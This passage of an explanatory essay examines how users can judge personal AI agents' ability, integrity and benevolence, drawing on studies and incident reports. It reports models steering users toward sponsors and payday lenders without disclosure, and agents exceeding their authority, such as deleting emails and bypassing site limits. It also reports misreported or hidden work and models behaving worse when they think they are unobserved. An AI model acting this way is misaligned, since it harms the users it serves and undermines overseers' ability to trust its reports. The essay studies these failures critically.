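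To see what drove the choices, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and modelled each choice as a sum of the customer's and the company's benefit, using weights much like λ above. They also included a baseline tendency to recommend sponsors, which was moderate to high in almost all the models. The cost to the customer affected most models' recommendations to some extent, but the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. Many models apparently favoured sponsors because their instructions mentioned them, regardless of how much the company would earn.

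In another experiment, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the condition. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never made the sponsored flight sound better than the one the customer wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship either.

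*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. A user can easily try this with her own agent, but it helps only if she is there to ask and the agent includes the best offers in the table.

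A comparison of sponsored products would not help someone who shouldn't buy any of them. Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. In conversations where a user described financial distress, the open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

These experiments show how models behave when a company asks them to favour sponsors. They are not evidence that the maker of any personal agent has asked its model to do this.

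### Whether people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how sponsorship affects people's choices. They asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

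| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

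The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. It is zero for anyone who noticed no bias, and most people scored zero. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, only 22% reported any steering, but those who did usually identified the book it had favoured.

The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed a book was sponsored but did not connect this with the chatbot's arguments for it. A more specific disclosure may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade them reduced its influence, although that experiment concerned their views on issues, not purchases.

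The chatbots often steered people toward sponsored books by attaching caveats to the other books or describing them flatly. Conversations in which they did this more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. A user who checked each statement might find nothing false. To detect the steering, she would have to notice that her agent praised one option more than the others, and that this option was usually sponsored.

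It is less clear how much the steering harmed anyone. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and people were about as willing to give up their book for a dollar whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. The same steering could do far more harm if the product were a bad insurance policy.

### What companies promise

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company promises that ads will be clearly labeled and will not influence answers. The ads appear in the Free and Go versions. Users can avoid them by paying for Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer free messages a day. Chief executive Sam Altman said in a post that the company would not take money to influence ChatGPT's answers and would keep conversations private from advertisers (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises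 Answers Will Stay Independent*).

In August, OpenAI extended the advertising to 31 European markets, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which cites an estimate that ads appear in 10% to 14% of sessions about product recommendations. That month OpenAI also began to allow some health and finance ads, and it had changed its rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

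*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a separate model now interprets what a user wants during a conversation and runs auctions for advertising space. This is compatible with OpenAI's promises, since the conversation influences the ads and not the reverse, and advertisers don't need to see it. But it gives the company a reason to prefer conversations that reveal an intention to buy. OpenAI has also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) doubts that this will last, because a company that earns money from ads will find it hard not to aim for more of them. He prefers that subscriptions remain the main business.

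In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking a business's ad. These agents resemble a shop's representative more than a general assistant. A user who has learned to trust ChatGPT's advice has no reason to extend that trust to a sponsored agent.

Anthropic rules out ads in Claude, although Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the company's stock market listing and financial commitments could test that position. Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising.

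A company that bans ads could still take commissions, which matter more for an agent that buys things. Altman's promise would forbid a payment that changes a recommendation, but seems to permit a fee on a purchase that ChatGPT would have recommended anyway. A user who sees only the purchase cannot tell whether a payment changed the recommendation. These promises are evidence about the makers' commitments, but would be more useful to users if they named the sellers that pay and came with outside audits.

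### Pleasing a user and serving her

An agent can also fail its user without favouring a sponsor, by giving her what she likes now instead of what she will care about later. Suppose it notices that she has not been to her gym for four months. It could suggest that she cancel the membership, or it could agree that she will go more often in January. The second response is more pleasant and may earn a better rating, as the experiments on sycophancy suggest. By April, she could tell from her bank statements and the gym's attendance record which response served her better.

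After one conversation, a user usually can't tell whether an agent is trying to do what is good for her or only what pleases her. Most of the time the same action does both, so the two kinds of agent would behave alike. When the two aims conflict, she feels the pleasure immediately, while the harm comes later or never becomes visible. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used a search page, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

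An agent can still be benevolent when it does what the user wants. She may value the gym membership as encouragement, and an agent that cancelled it against her wishes would be substituting its judgment for hers. A fairer standard is what she would choose if she knew the relevant facts, including who was paying. Salvi and colleagues came close to measuring this when they told people which books were sponsored and let them reconsider. The share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Most of those who had kept their book still did, but they never saw what an impartial adviser would have recommended.

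Over several months, a user could track whether she uses what the agent buys, how often she returns it, and how its prices compare with those she finds elsewhere. She could also look for advice that costs the agent's maker money. Recommending a cheaper version of the agent's own subscription is better evidence of benevolence than finding her a discount on shoes.

Repeated mistakes can help a user distinguish disloyalty from carelessness. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent favours sellers that pay its maker, and it makes a poor purchase from one of them. Assume that careless and disloyal agents make the same number of poor purchases, but a careless agent makes half of them from sellers that pay and a disloyal agent makes all of them there. The odds that hers is disloyal rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. After five poor purchases, all from sellers that pay, the odds are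 32:9, or about 78%. She can only make this calculation if she knows which sellers pay and can recognise a poor purchase.

If the maker starts taking commissions in June, she can also compare the agent's purchases before and after. A sudden shift towards the maker's new partners would be suspicious if their prices and quality had not improved. She could infer little about the agent's current behaviour from its good behaviour before June, when the maker took no commissions.

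## How can an agent show integrity?

An agent that always finds its user the cheapest internet contract may still read her private letters to find an account number. If it does, it serves her interests but fails to show integrity, because it breaks a rule she cares about. People differ in the principles they want an agent to keep, but almost anyone who gives an agent access to their accounts wants it to stay within the authority they granted, report truthfully what it did and failed to do, and behave the same whether or not anyone is observing it.

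She can check all three without knowing anything about the agent's motives, by comparing its actions with her instructions, its reports with her bank's records, and its behavior when she is watching with its behavior when she is not. The last comparison is the hardest because she has to observe the agent without it being able to tell.

### Regretting a task that went well

An agent's use of its authority can trouble a user even when the result is good. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had never used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5 after each task.

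| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when they described what was confusing or risky about the task. The assignment check had higher stakes, because a mistake could lead a student to submit the wrong version of graded work. But in that task OpenClaw only named the file, and the student could open it before submitting. Students trusted the agent more on the assignment check than on the email task (3.80 vs. 3.10) and felt much less need to approve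 its actions (2.40 vs. 4.65).

Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction to the email delegation "regret". A user who feels regret understands what the agent did and accepts that it did the job competently, but wishes it had asked her first. A better model might help if the email were badly written, and a clearer explanation might help if the agent's actions had baffled her, but neither would let her decide whether to send the email.

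Unlike the assignment check, the email went to another person, could not be recalled and might affect a student's standing with a professor. Because these differences occurred together, the researchers conclude only that high stakes are not enough to produce the reaction. Something else about the action must contribute, plausibly that it is irreversible or commits the user in front of others. To find out which, researchers would have to vary these features separately while keeping the stakes the same.

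Students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so part of the drop in trust may reflect the email's quality. Their assignment was to have the agent write and send the email, so OpenClaw had arguably done what they asked. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. An agent can therefore cause delegation regret while following its instructions exactly, because people sometimes give an agent more authority than they want it to have. To judge an agent's integrity, researchers need to know the limits of its authority before it acted.

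### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) defined in advance which actions would exceed an agent's authority. They developed 286 tasks for a simulated environment from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. Each task has a contract listing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that exceed the authority the instruction grants. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there in the user's name.

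A run counted as overstepping if the agent took at least one of the listed actions, whether or not it completed the task or harmed anyone. The environment did not block those actions, because being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it. The agent could complete every task without taking any of these actions. It could also ask questions of a simulated user, who refused any proposal that went beyond the contract.

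The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Each of the 24 combinations attempted every task, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one version of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one version of GLM 5.3. An AI model judged the runs. A person independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model's verdict on overstepping in 97% of those cases.

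How often an agent overstepped depended on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. The same model may therefore not respect a user's limits equally well in a different app.

Agents were no less likely to overstep when they completed a task. They overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs, almost exactly the overall rate, and combinations that completed more tasks overstepped about as often as the others. Agents also overstepped in runs where they failed the task. For example, when a user asked for this quarter's target figure, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

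These differences are large enough to change whether an agent is worth using. The agent in the earlier example pays routine bills correctly 95% of the time, and its user gains 10 when things go well and loses 40 when they don't. If it oversteps at the lowest rate in the study, the probability that it pays a bill correctly without overstepping is 0.95 × 0.895 = 0.85, and she gains about 2.5 per bill on average. At the highest rate, the probability is 0.95 × 0.734 = 0.70, and she loses about 5.1 per bill on average.

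The rates probably don't apply to paying bills. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. But they based their tasks on known failures and put the agent under some pressure to repeat them, which should make overstepping more common than in ordinary errands. However, they counted only the actions listed for each task, so they will have missed others. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

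Agents overstepped at nearly the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). They also did not clearly hold back when overstepping would directly harm safety or privacy. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs with such harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A safety test that looked only for direct harm would have missed the 36.6% of all oversteps that occurred in tasks without it.

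In another 87 pairs, the researchers compared malicious instructions hidden in the agent's environment with the ordinary pressures of a task. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) lists examples of these pressures, including vague instructions, conflicting permissions, and something out of bounds that is temptingly close to the task. A user can reduce the risk from hidden instructions by keeping her agent away from untrusted websites, but it will still face plenty of ordinary pressures in her own inbox.

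An agent that consults its user before completing a task gives some evidence of integrity. Agents that consulted the simulated user first overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after controlling for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the restraint. Perhaps some tasks had more obvious boundaries, which made agents both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. The simulated user also never got tired of questions or approved something carelessly, as a real user might.

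### Oversteps in real use

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles, she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. It had followed the same routine on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its working memory, then started deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

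If that explanation is right, the agent forgot her rule rather than deciding to ignore it, which is closer to a failure of ability. The emails were gone either way, but knowing the cause helps predict what the agent will do next. A forgetful agent is most dangerous on long tasks with a lot of material, and a better memory might fix the problem. An agent that overrides rules it still remembers could do so on a task of any length.

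The agent's own account did not settle whether it still had Yue's instruction during the deletions. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. That reply suggests the instruction had not been lost. But her question mentioned the instruction, so the agent could have said it remembered even if it no longer had the instruction while it was deleting.

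An agent can also break rules that other people have set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data and tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that during one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Even so, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

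An agent acts in its user's name, so if it gets a document without paying the fee, the document's owner may hold her responsible, even if she is glad to have avoided the fee. She also has some reason to worry that an agent that tries to get around a website's restriction would try to get around her spending limit too, though these cases don't show that it would.

### Reporting what happened

A user who does not watch her agent depends on its reports. The agent can mislead her by reporting work it did not do or by leaving out something it did.

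False claims of success are expensive because they delay the remedy. Suppose an agent handles disputed bills correctly 70% of the time, and each success gains the user 10. If it reports a failure immediately, she can deal with the bill herself and loses only 5. If it claims to have succeeded, she finds out from a penalty notice and loses 40. Let h be the share of its failures that the agent reports. The value of delegating a disputed bill is then

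0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × [5h + 40(1 − h)]

An agent that reports every failure is worth 5.5 per bill to the user, while one that always claims success costs her 5. She breaks even when h, the share of failures the agent reports, is about 0.48. Honesty about failure can therefore make an agent worth using even if its skill doesn't improve. False claims also make her overestimate that skill. If she relies on the reports of an agent that always claims success, she will count 100 successes where there were 70.

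An agent can make a false report without being dishonest. For example, it may report a successful payment because a supplier's website showed a confirmation page, but the website then rejects the payment an hour later. The user loses as much as if the agent had lied. Checking the account before reporting would prevent this mistake, but a dishonest agent might check the account and still report success.

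On the scheduling task in the student study, OpenClaw also wrote a file to the student's folder. The file surprised eight of the 20 students, and one complained that OpenClaw hadn't mentioned it. An extra schedule does no harm, but a user who learns that her agent doesn't mention such things has to look through her folders to find out what else it has done.

Anthropic has published case studies of more serious examples, in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program's code or mislabelled transcripts. The company presents them as starting points for developers to measure similar failures and build safeguards. The case studies show that models can do these things, but not how often agents mislead their users.

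An agent can also exceed its authority without hiding what it did. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude had gone too far during cybersecurity exercises, and reported that the model never tried to hide evidence of its actions. Conversely, an agent could respect every limit and still claim to have finished work it had abandoned. Users should therefore not infer that an agent's reports are false because it overstepped, or that it will keep to their limits because its reports are accurate.

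The best evidence of whether an agent's report is true comes from records the agent did not write, such as a bank statement, a supplier's account page or an email provider's folder of sent messages. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method for tasks involving files, comparing the files after each run with their original state. Researchers could count false reports the same way, by checking each claim in an agent's final message against what had changed.

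### Statements about honesty

A maker could also have an agent talk about its own integrity. Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether this helps people trust an agent appropriately, in their experiment on estimating calories. They analysed data from 160 people, who each saw 15 pictures of dishes from around the world and chose one of four calorie counts for each. After each choice, an AI assistant gave its own answer with an explanation. Participants ticked a box if they thought the assistant was the better judge of that dish, then chose whether to submit its answer or their own. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, and the researchers offered gift vouchers as an incentive to score well. Participants then saw the correct answer and could adjust their overall trust in the assistant on a scale from 0 to 100.

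For every participant, the assistant was right on 11 of the 15 dishes and made its errors in the same rounds, but the researchers varied its explanations. In the baseline version, the assistant named its data source and gave its answer. In the honesty version, it began by saying that honesty was important and then described how unsure it was. In the transparency version, it explained how it had reached its answer. In the fourth version, it disclosed possible bias, explaining for one curry that the people who had labelled the picture's ingredients all came from Western countries and that none was listed as a chef.

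As described earlier, Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate when a participant correctly judged who was better at a dish and chose accordingly. The last column below also includes cases where participants chose well but contradicted their stated belief.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Overtrust | Undertrust | Good choices in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 74.5% |
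| Honesty about uncertainty | 43.3% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 71.8% |
| Transparency about process | 41.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 71.2% |
| Disclosure of possible bias | 55.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 77.0% |

The assistant that disclosed possible bias was the only version that significantly increased appropriate trust. Its users had the lowest undertrust and the highest overtrust, which suggests that the disclosure did not make them more wary, although neither difference was statistically significant. One participant reasoned that an assistant that admitted bias in its data was more trustworthy than their own common sense.

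The improvement is also smaller than the first column suggests. People who saw the bias disclosures made a good choice 77.0% of the time, only 2.5 percentage points more than the baseline group. Most of the gain in appropriate trust came from people whose choices matched their beliefs about who was the better judge. In the baseline group, people often chose well while saying that the other party was the better judge. Agreement between beliefs and choices is useful because a person who chooses well for the wrong reason may not do so next time.

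The honesty explanations, by contrast, raised people's felt trust on the 100-point scale and reduced how much it fell after errors. In the study's statistical model, a wrong answer that followed a right one lowered trust by about 14 points with the baseline explanation and about 9 with the honesty explanation. When the assistant had just been wrong, people who saw the honesty explanation trusted it 7.84 points more than the baseline group did. Disclosing bias did not significantly raise felt trust.

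A developer would therefore choose the honesty version if they tested these explanations with a trust questionnaire, but the bias disclosures if they measured appropriate trust. The smaller drop in trust after an error may have been reasonable, since a single mistake is weak evidence against an assistant that is usually right. But the people whose trust fell less were not detectably better at deciding when to use the assistant.

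Besides expressing different principles, the three longer explanations each contained different information and had more than twice as many words as the baseline. The bias disclosures may have worked by giving people specific reasons to doubt or accept an answer, rather than by making the assistant seem principled. A personal agent could give its user such a reason by saying that it had compared prices from only three providers.

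A general declaration of honesty does not help a user judge whether to trust an agent. One participant who saw the honesty version trusted the assistant because it mostly talked about being honest and seemed honest. Any developer can add the same declaration to an agent that lies, so trust based on it is unwarranted.

### When nobody is watching

A new user who reads everything her agent does for the first few weeks learns only how it behaves under supervision.

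Makers face the same problem when they test an agent before release. Models often recognise that they are in a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of integrity. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. The scenarios let it act harmfully for its own ends, for instance by leaking sensitive information to a competitor. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

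Claude reached its own conclusion in each run, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap. The finding is also old for this field, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the blackmail scenarios from the same research.

In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic made a more direct comparison. It edited a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its situation was real. The model went on the attack anyway, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A maker cannot correct its test results by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse outside tests, because believing that a situation is real seems to affect models differently in different cases.

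A user can avoid some of these difficulties by checking the agent's work in ways it cannot predict. Each month, she could pick five payments at random after they have gone through and compare them with her instructions and her bank statement. If the agent sees nothing that hints at which payments she will pick, it cannot choose to behave better on those than on the rest. This would not work if she announced the check beforehand or always chose the largest payments.

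Makers can examine outputs after the fact on a much larger scale. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates include only the cases that the monitoring recognised. They are also per output, and an agent may produce hundreds of outputs in one task.

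## What can a record of past interactions prove?

A user who checks a few of her agent's payments every month builds up a record. Probability theory shows how much a perfectly rational person could learn from it, which is less than one might expect. Few people reason this way, but the calculation gives a standard for judging their reasoning.

### A hundred clean emails

Suppose the agent answers emails, and each reply is acceptable with the same unknown probability θ, independently of the others. The user starts with no idea what θ is, so she treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting belief is her prior. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies it by the probability of what she then observes. The probability of n acceptable replies in a row is θⁿ, so her new belief about θ has the density (n + 1)θⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the total probability equal 1. The success rate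 she should now expect is

∫₀¹ θ · (n + 1)θⁿ dθ = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

If only s of the n replies were acceptable, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. She expects a success rate of 50% before the first email, 92% after ten acceptable replies and 99% after a hundred. One failure among the hundred would lower the last figure to 98%.

A user's prior matters mainly at the start. Someone who has read good reviews might start with an estimate of 90%, as if she had already seen eight clean replies. After a hundred clean replies, her estimate is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher than that of the user who started with no idea.

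The expected rate is the figure to compare with the delegation threshold. Four clean results are enough to pass an 80% threshold, but a 99% threshold takes 99 clean results.

An expected rate of 99% still leaves room for a worse agent. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean results is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95% upper bound: an agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. A hundred clean emails therefore leave open a failure rate of up to 3%. To rule out one failure in a thousand, the user would need about 3,000 clean emails, which would take more than eight years at one a day. If the record contains one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

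The threshold for transferring a deposit on a flat was 99%, so she would need about 300 transfers without an error to be this confident that the agent was good enough. Few people make that many large transfers in a lifetime.

The formula also assumes that each result is independent evidence. Kelly and colleagues found that the failures of the leading models cluster on particular questions. Twelve monthly payments of the same amount to the same supplier may therefore be closer to one trial than to twelve.

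### Failures nobody notices

A record includes a failure only if someone noticed it. If an agent fails at 10% of its tasks and the user notices 30% of those failures, she will see failures in 3% of tasks. Suppose she gains 10 from each success and loses 190 from each failure. Based on her record, she would expect to gain 4 per task on average by delegating, but she would actually lose 10.

If a user notices only a share d of an agent's failures, a clean record of n tasks puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. With d at 30%, a user who sees no mistakes in 100 emails can't rule out a failure rate of about 10%. Checking 30 randomly chosen emails thoroughly enough to catch every mistake, and finding none, would give the same bound.

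To correct for the failures she misses, she needs to estimate d, and she can't do that from her own record. She could ask an accountant to go through last year's payments. If he found ten failures and she had noticed three of them, d would be about 30%. For emails, she might have to ask the people who received them.

Some failures also take time to appear. A tax office may not question a return until a year after the agent filed it, so the most recent part of a record tends to show fewer failures than it eventually will.

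### Easy tasks and new models

People sensibly try an agent on easy, low-stakes tasks first, so the record is less informative about harder or higher-stakes ones. Suppose a user's hundred clean results consist of 95 routine bills and five disputed ones. The 3% bound holds for bills in that mixture. For disputed bills alone, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%, because she has only five results. If she now hands over all her disputes because of the agent's perfect record, she is relying almost entirely on evidence from routine bills.

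A record can also go out of date when an agent is updated under the same name. Manzini and colleagues point out that people who know an older version of an assistant may underestimate what an update enables it to do, including harmful things. For example, an update might let the assistant initiate payments or imitate the user's voice on the telephone, and the user would have no record of how it uses those abilities.

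Between July and November 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. A user who gave the agent one task a day would have collected about 120 results in that time, enough to rule out a failure rate above 2.5% if all were clean and came from the same model. She needn't discard old results when the model changes, since makers usually build on the previous model. But if she counts each old result as a fifth of a new one, a hundred clean results count as only 20, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. How much to discount depends on what the maker changed, which she often can't see. Zhang and colleagues found that new software around a model can also change how often the agent oversteps, even when the model stays the same.

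### Good behaviour until the stakes rise

We have so far assumed that the agent has a fixed chance of failure on each kind of task. But an agent or maker whose aims differ from the user's could behave well while doing so serves those aims, and stop when it no longer does. Game theorists study this problem under the name of reputation.

Suppose a maker earns $20 a month from a user, and values each month's earnings 5% less than those of the month before. If v is the monthly profit and δ is the discount factor, here 0.95, the user's future custom is worth

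δv / (1 − δ) = 0.95 × 20 / 0.05 = $380

The maker could have the agent recommend a worse product and collect a commission g. The user notices with probability d, and leaves if she does. Steering her is then profitable if

g > d × 380

If she always noticed, the maker would gain from steering her only when the commission was above $380. If she notices one time in ten, the cutoff is $38. The agent would choose honestly among groceries that pay a dollar or two, and then sign her up with an internet provider because it pays $80.

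She can't detect this from a long record of grocery orders. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent is strategic in this sense, and that otherwise it is loyal. Both kinds of agent behave identically below the cutoff, so after 1,000 clean grocery orders, the probability that hers is strategic is still 10%. The 3/n rule would correctly put its failure rate on groceries below 0.3%, but the rule doesn't extend to choices above the cutoff.

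She could raise the stakes gradually. Each step that goes well rules out agents with a lower cutoff, but she has to risk more to test the next one.

Reputation restrains a maker more when users share what they find, because one person who exposes a pattern of steering can drive away many customers. This restraint weakens when the relationship is about to end, since a company that plans to shut down its agent next month has little future business to lose.

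These calculations don't show that any personal agent behaves this way. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. As training progressed, models could also increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what the user had asked for. A model shaped this way might do well wherever someone is likely to check its work, without planning to wait for higher stakes.

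### Why benevolence is the hardest to learn

The problems of detection and rarity affect ability, integrity and benevolence unequally. Suppose a user gives her agent 500 routine tasks in a year and sees no failures of any kind. In 50 of those tasks, the agent could have finished more easily by exceeding its authority, and in five, its maker would have gained from a choice that was worse for her.

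| What she wants to know | Occasions in the year | Share of failures she would notice | Highest failure rate still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at routine tasks | 500 | 90% | 0.7% |
| Integrity when overstepping would be easier | 50 | 50% | 12% |
| Benevolence when the maker would gain | 5 | 10% | 100% |

The last row gives no upper bound. Even an agent that chose the maker's interest every time would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through the year unnoticed. The user would therefore learn almost nothing about the agent's loyalty from a year of good service, though she might feel that the year had shown it.

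It is similarly difficult to judge an agent's ability at rare tasks from experience. Someone who contests two parking fines in ten years won't learn from them whether her agent is good at it. But she could have it draft an appeal for an invented case, then show the draft to a lawyer. It is harder to stage a realistic conflict between her interests and those of the agent's maker, because she doesn't know which sellers pay the maker.

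### What outsiders can add

Researchers can stage conflicts of this kind as often as they like, as Wu and colleagues did with sponsored flights. Outsiders can also pool the experience of many users and may be able to inspect the agent's maker as well as the agent.

Manzini and colleagues' three levels of evidence correspond roughly to existing documents. At the design level, makers publish system cards, which describe a model and its pre-release tests. At the organisational level, they publish commitments, risk reports and accounts of incidents. At the third level, independent evaluators check the makers' claims.

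Incident reports are useful for learning about rare failures that one user would probably never encounter. Anthropic's report of a false tip to the police shows that this can happen, which a user would not learn from a thousand tasks completed without error. But lists of incidents usually omit the total number of tasks, and ten incidents in a million tasks would suggest a much safer agent than ten in a thousand. A developer that looks harder for incidents will also find more to report.

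Manzini and colleagues compare the user to a hospital patient. She may know nothing about her doctor's motives, but professional norms, certificates and laws can still give her confidence in the treatment. They regard documentation about AI assistants as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof. They also note that a company can improve its reputation as soon as it signs a published commitment, but often faces few concrete consequences for breaking it.

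System cards are also limited if outsiders test only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how the company responds to a warning. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It had an interest in the proposal because it was preparing to do this work itself.

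### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting evaluators in autumn 2026, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like" access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine the unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

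Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic had more control over an earlier METR assessment of its claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions.

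OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will start a six-week pilot in December. It will examine whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

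Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including the reasoning the models write before they answer, and to many transcripts from past training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

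The ban on publishing results about internal models matters less to the user of a personal agent than to someone worried about what happens inside OpenAI, because her agent runs on a released model. It does matter to her if her agent will use an internal model next.

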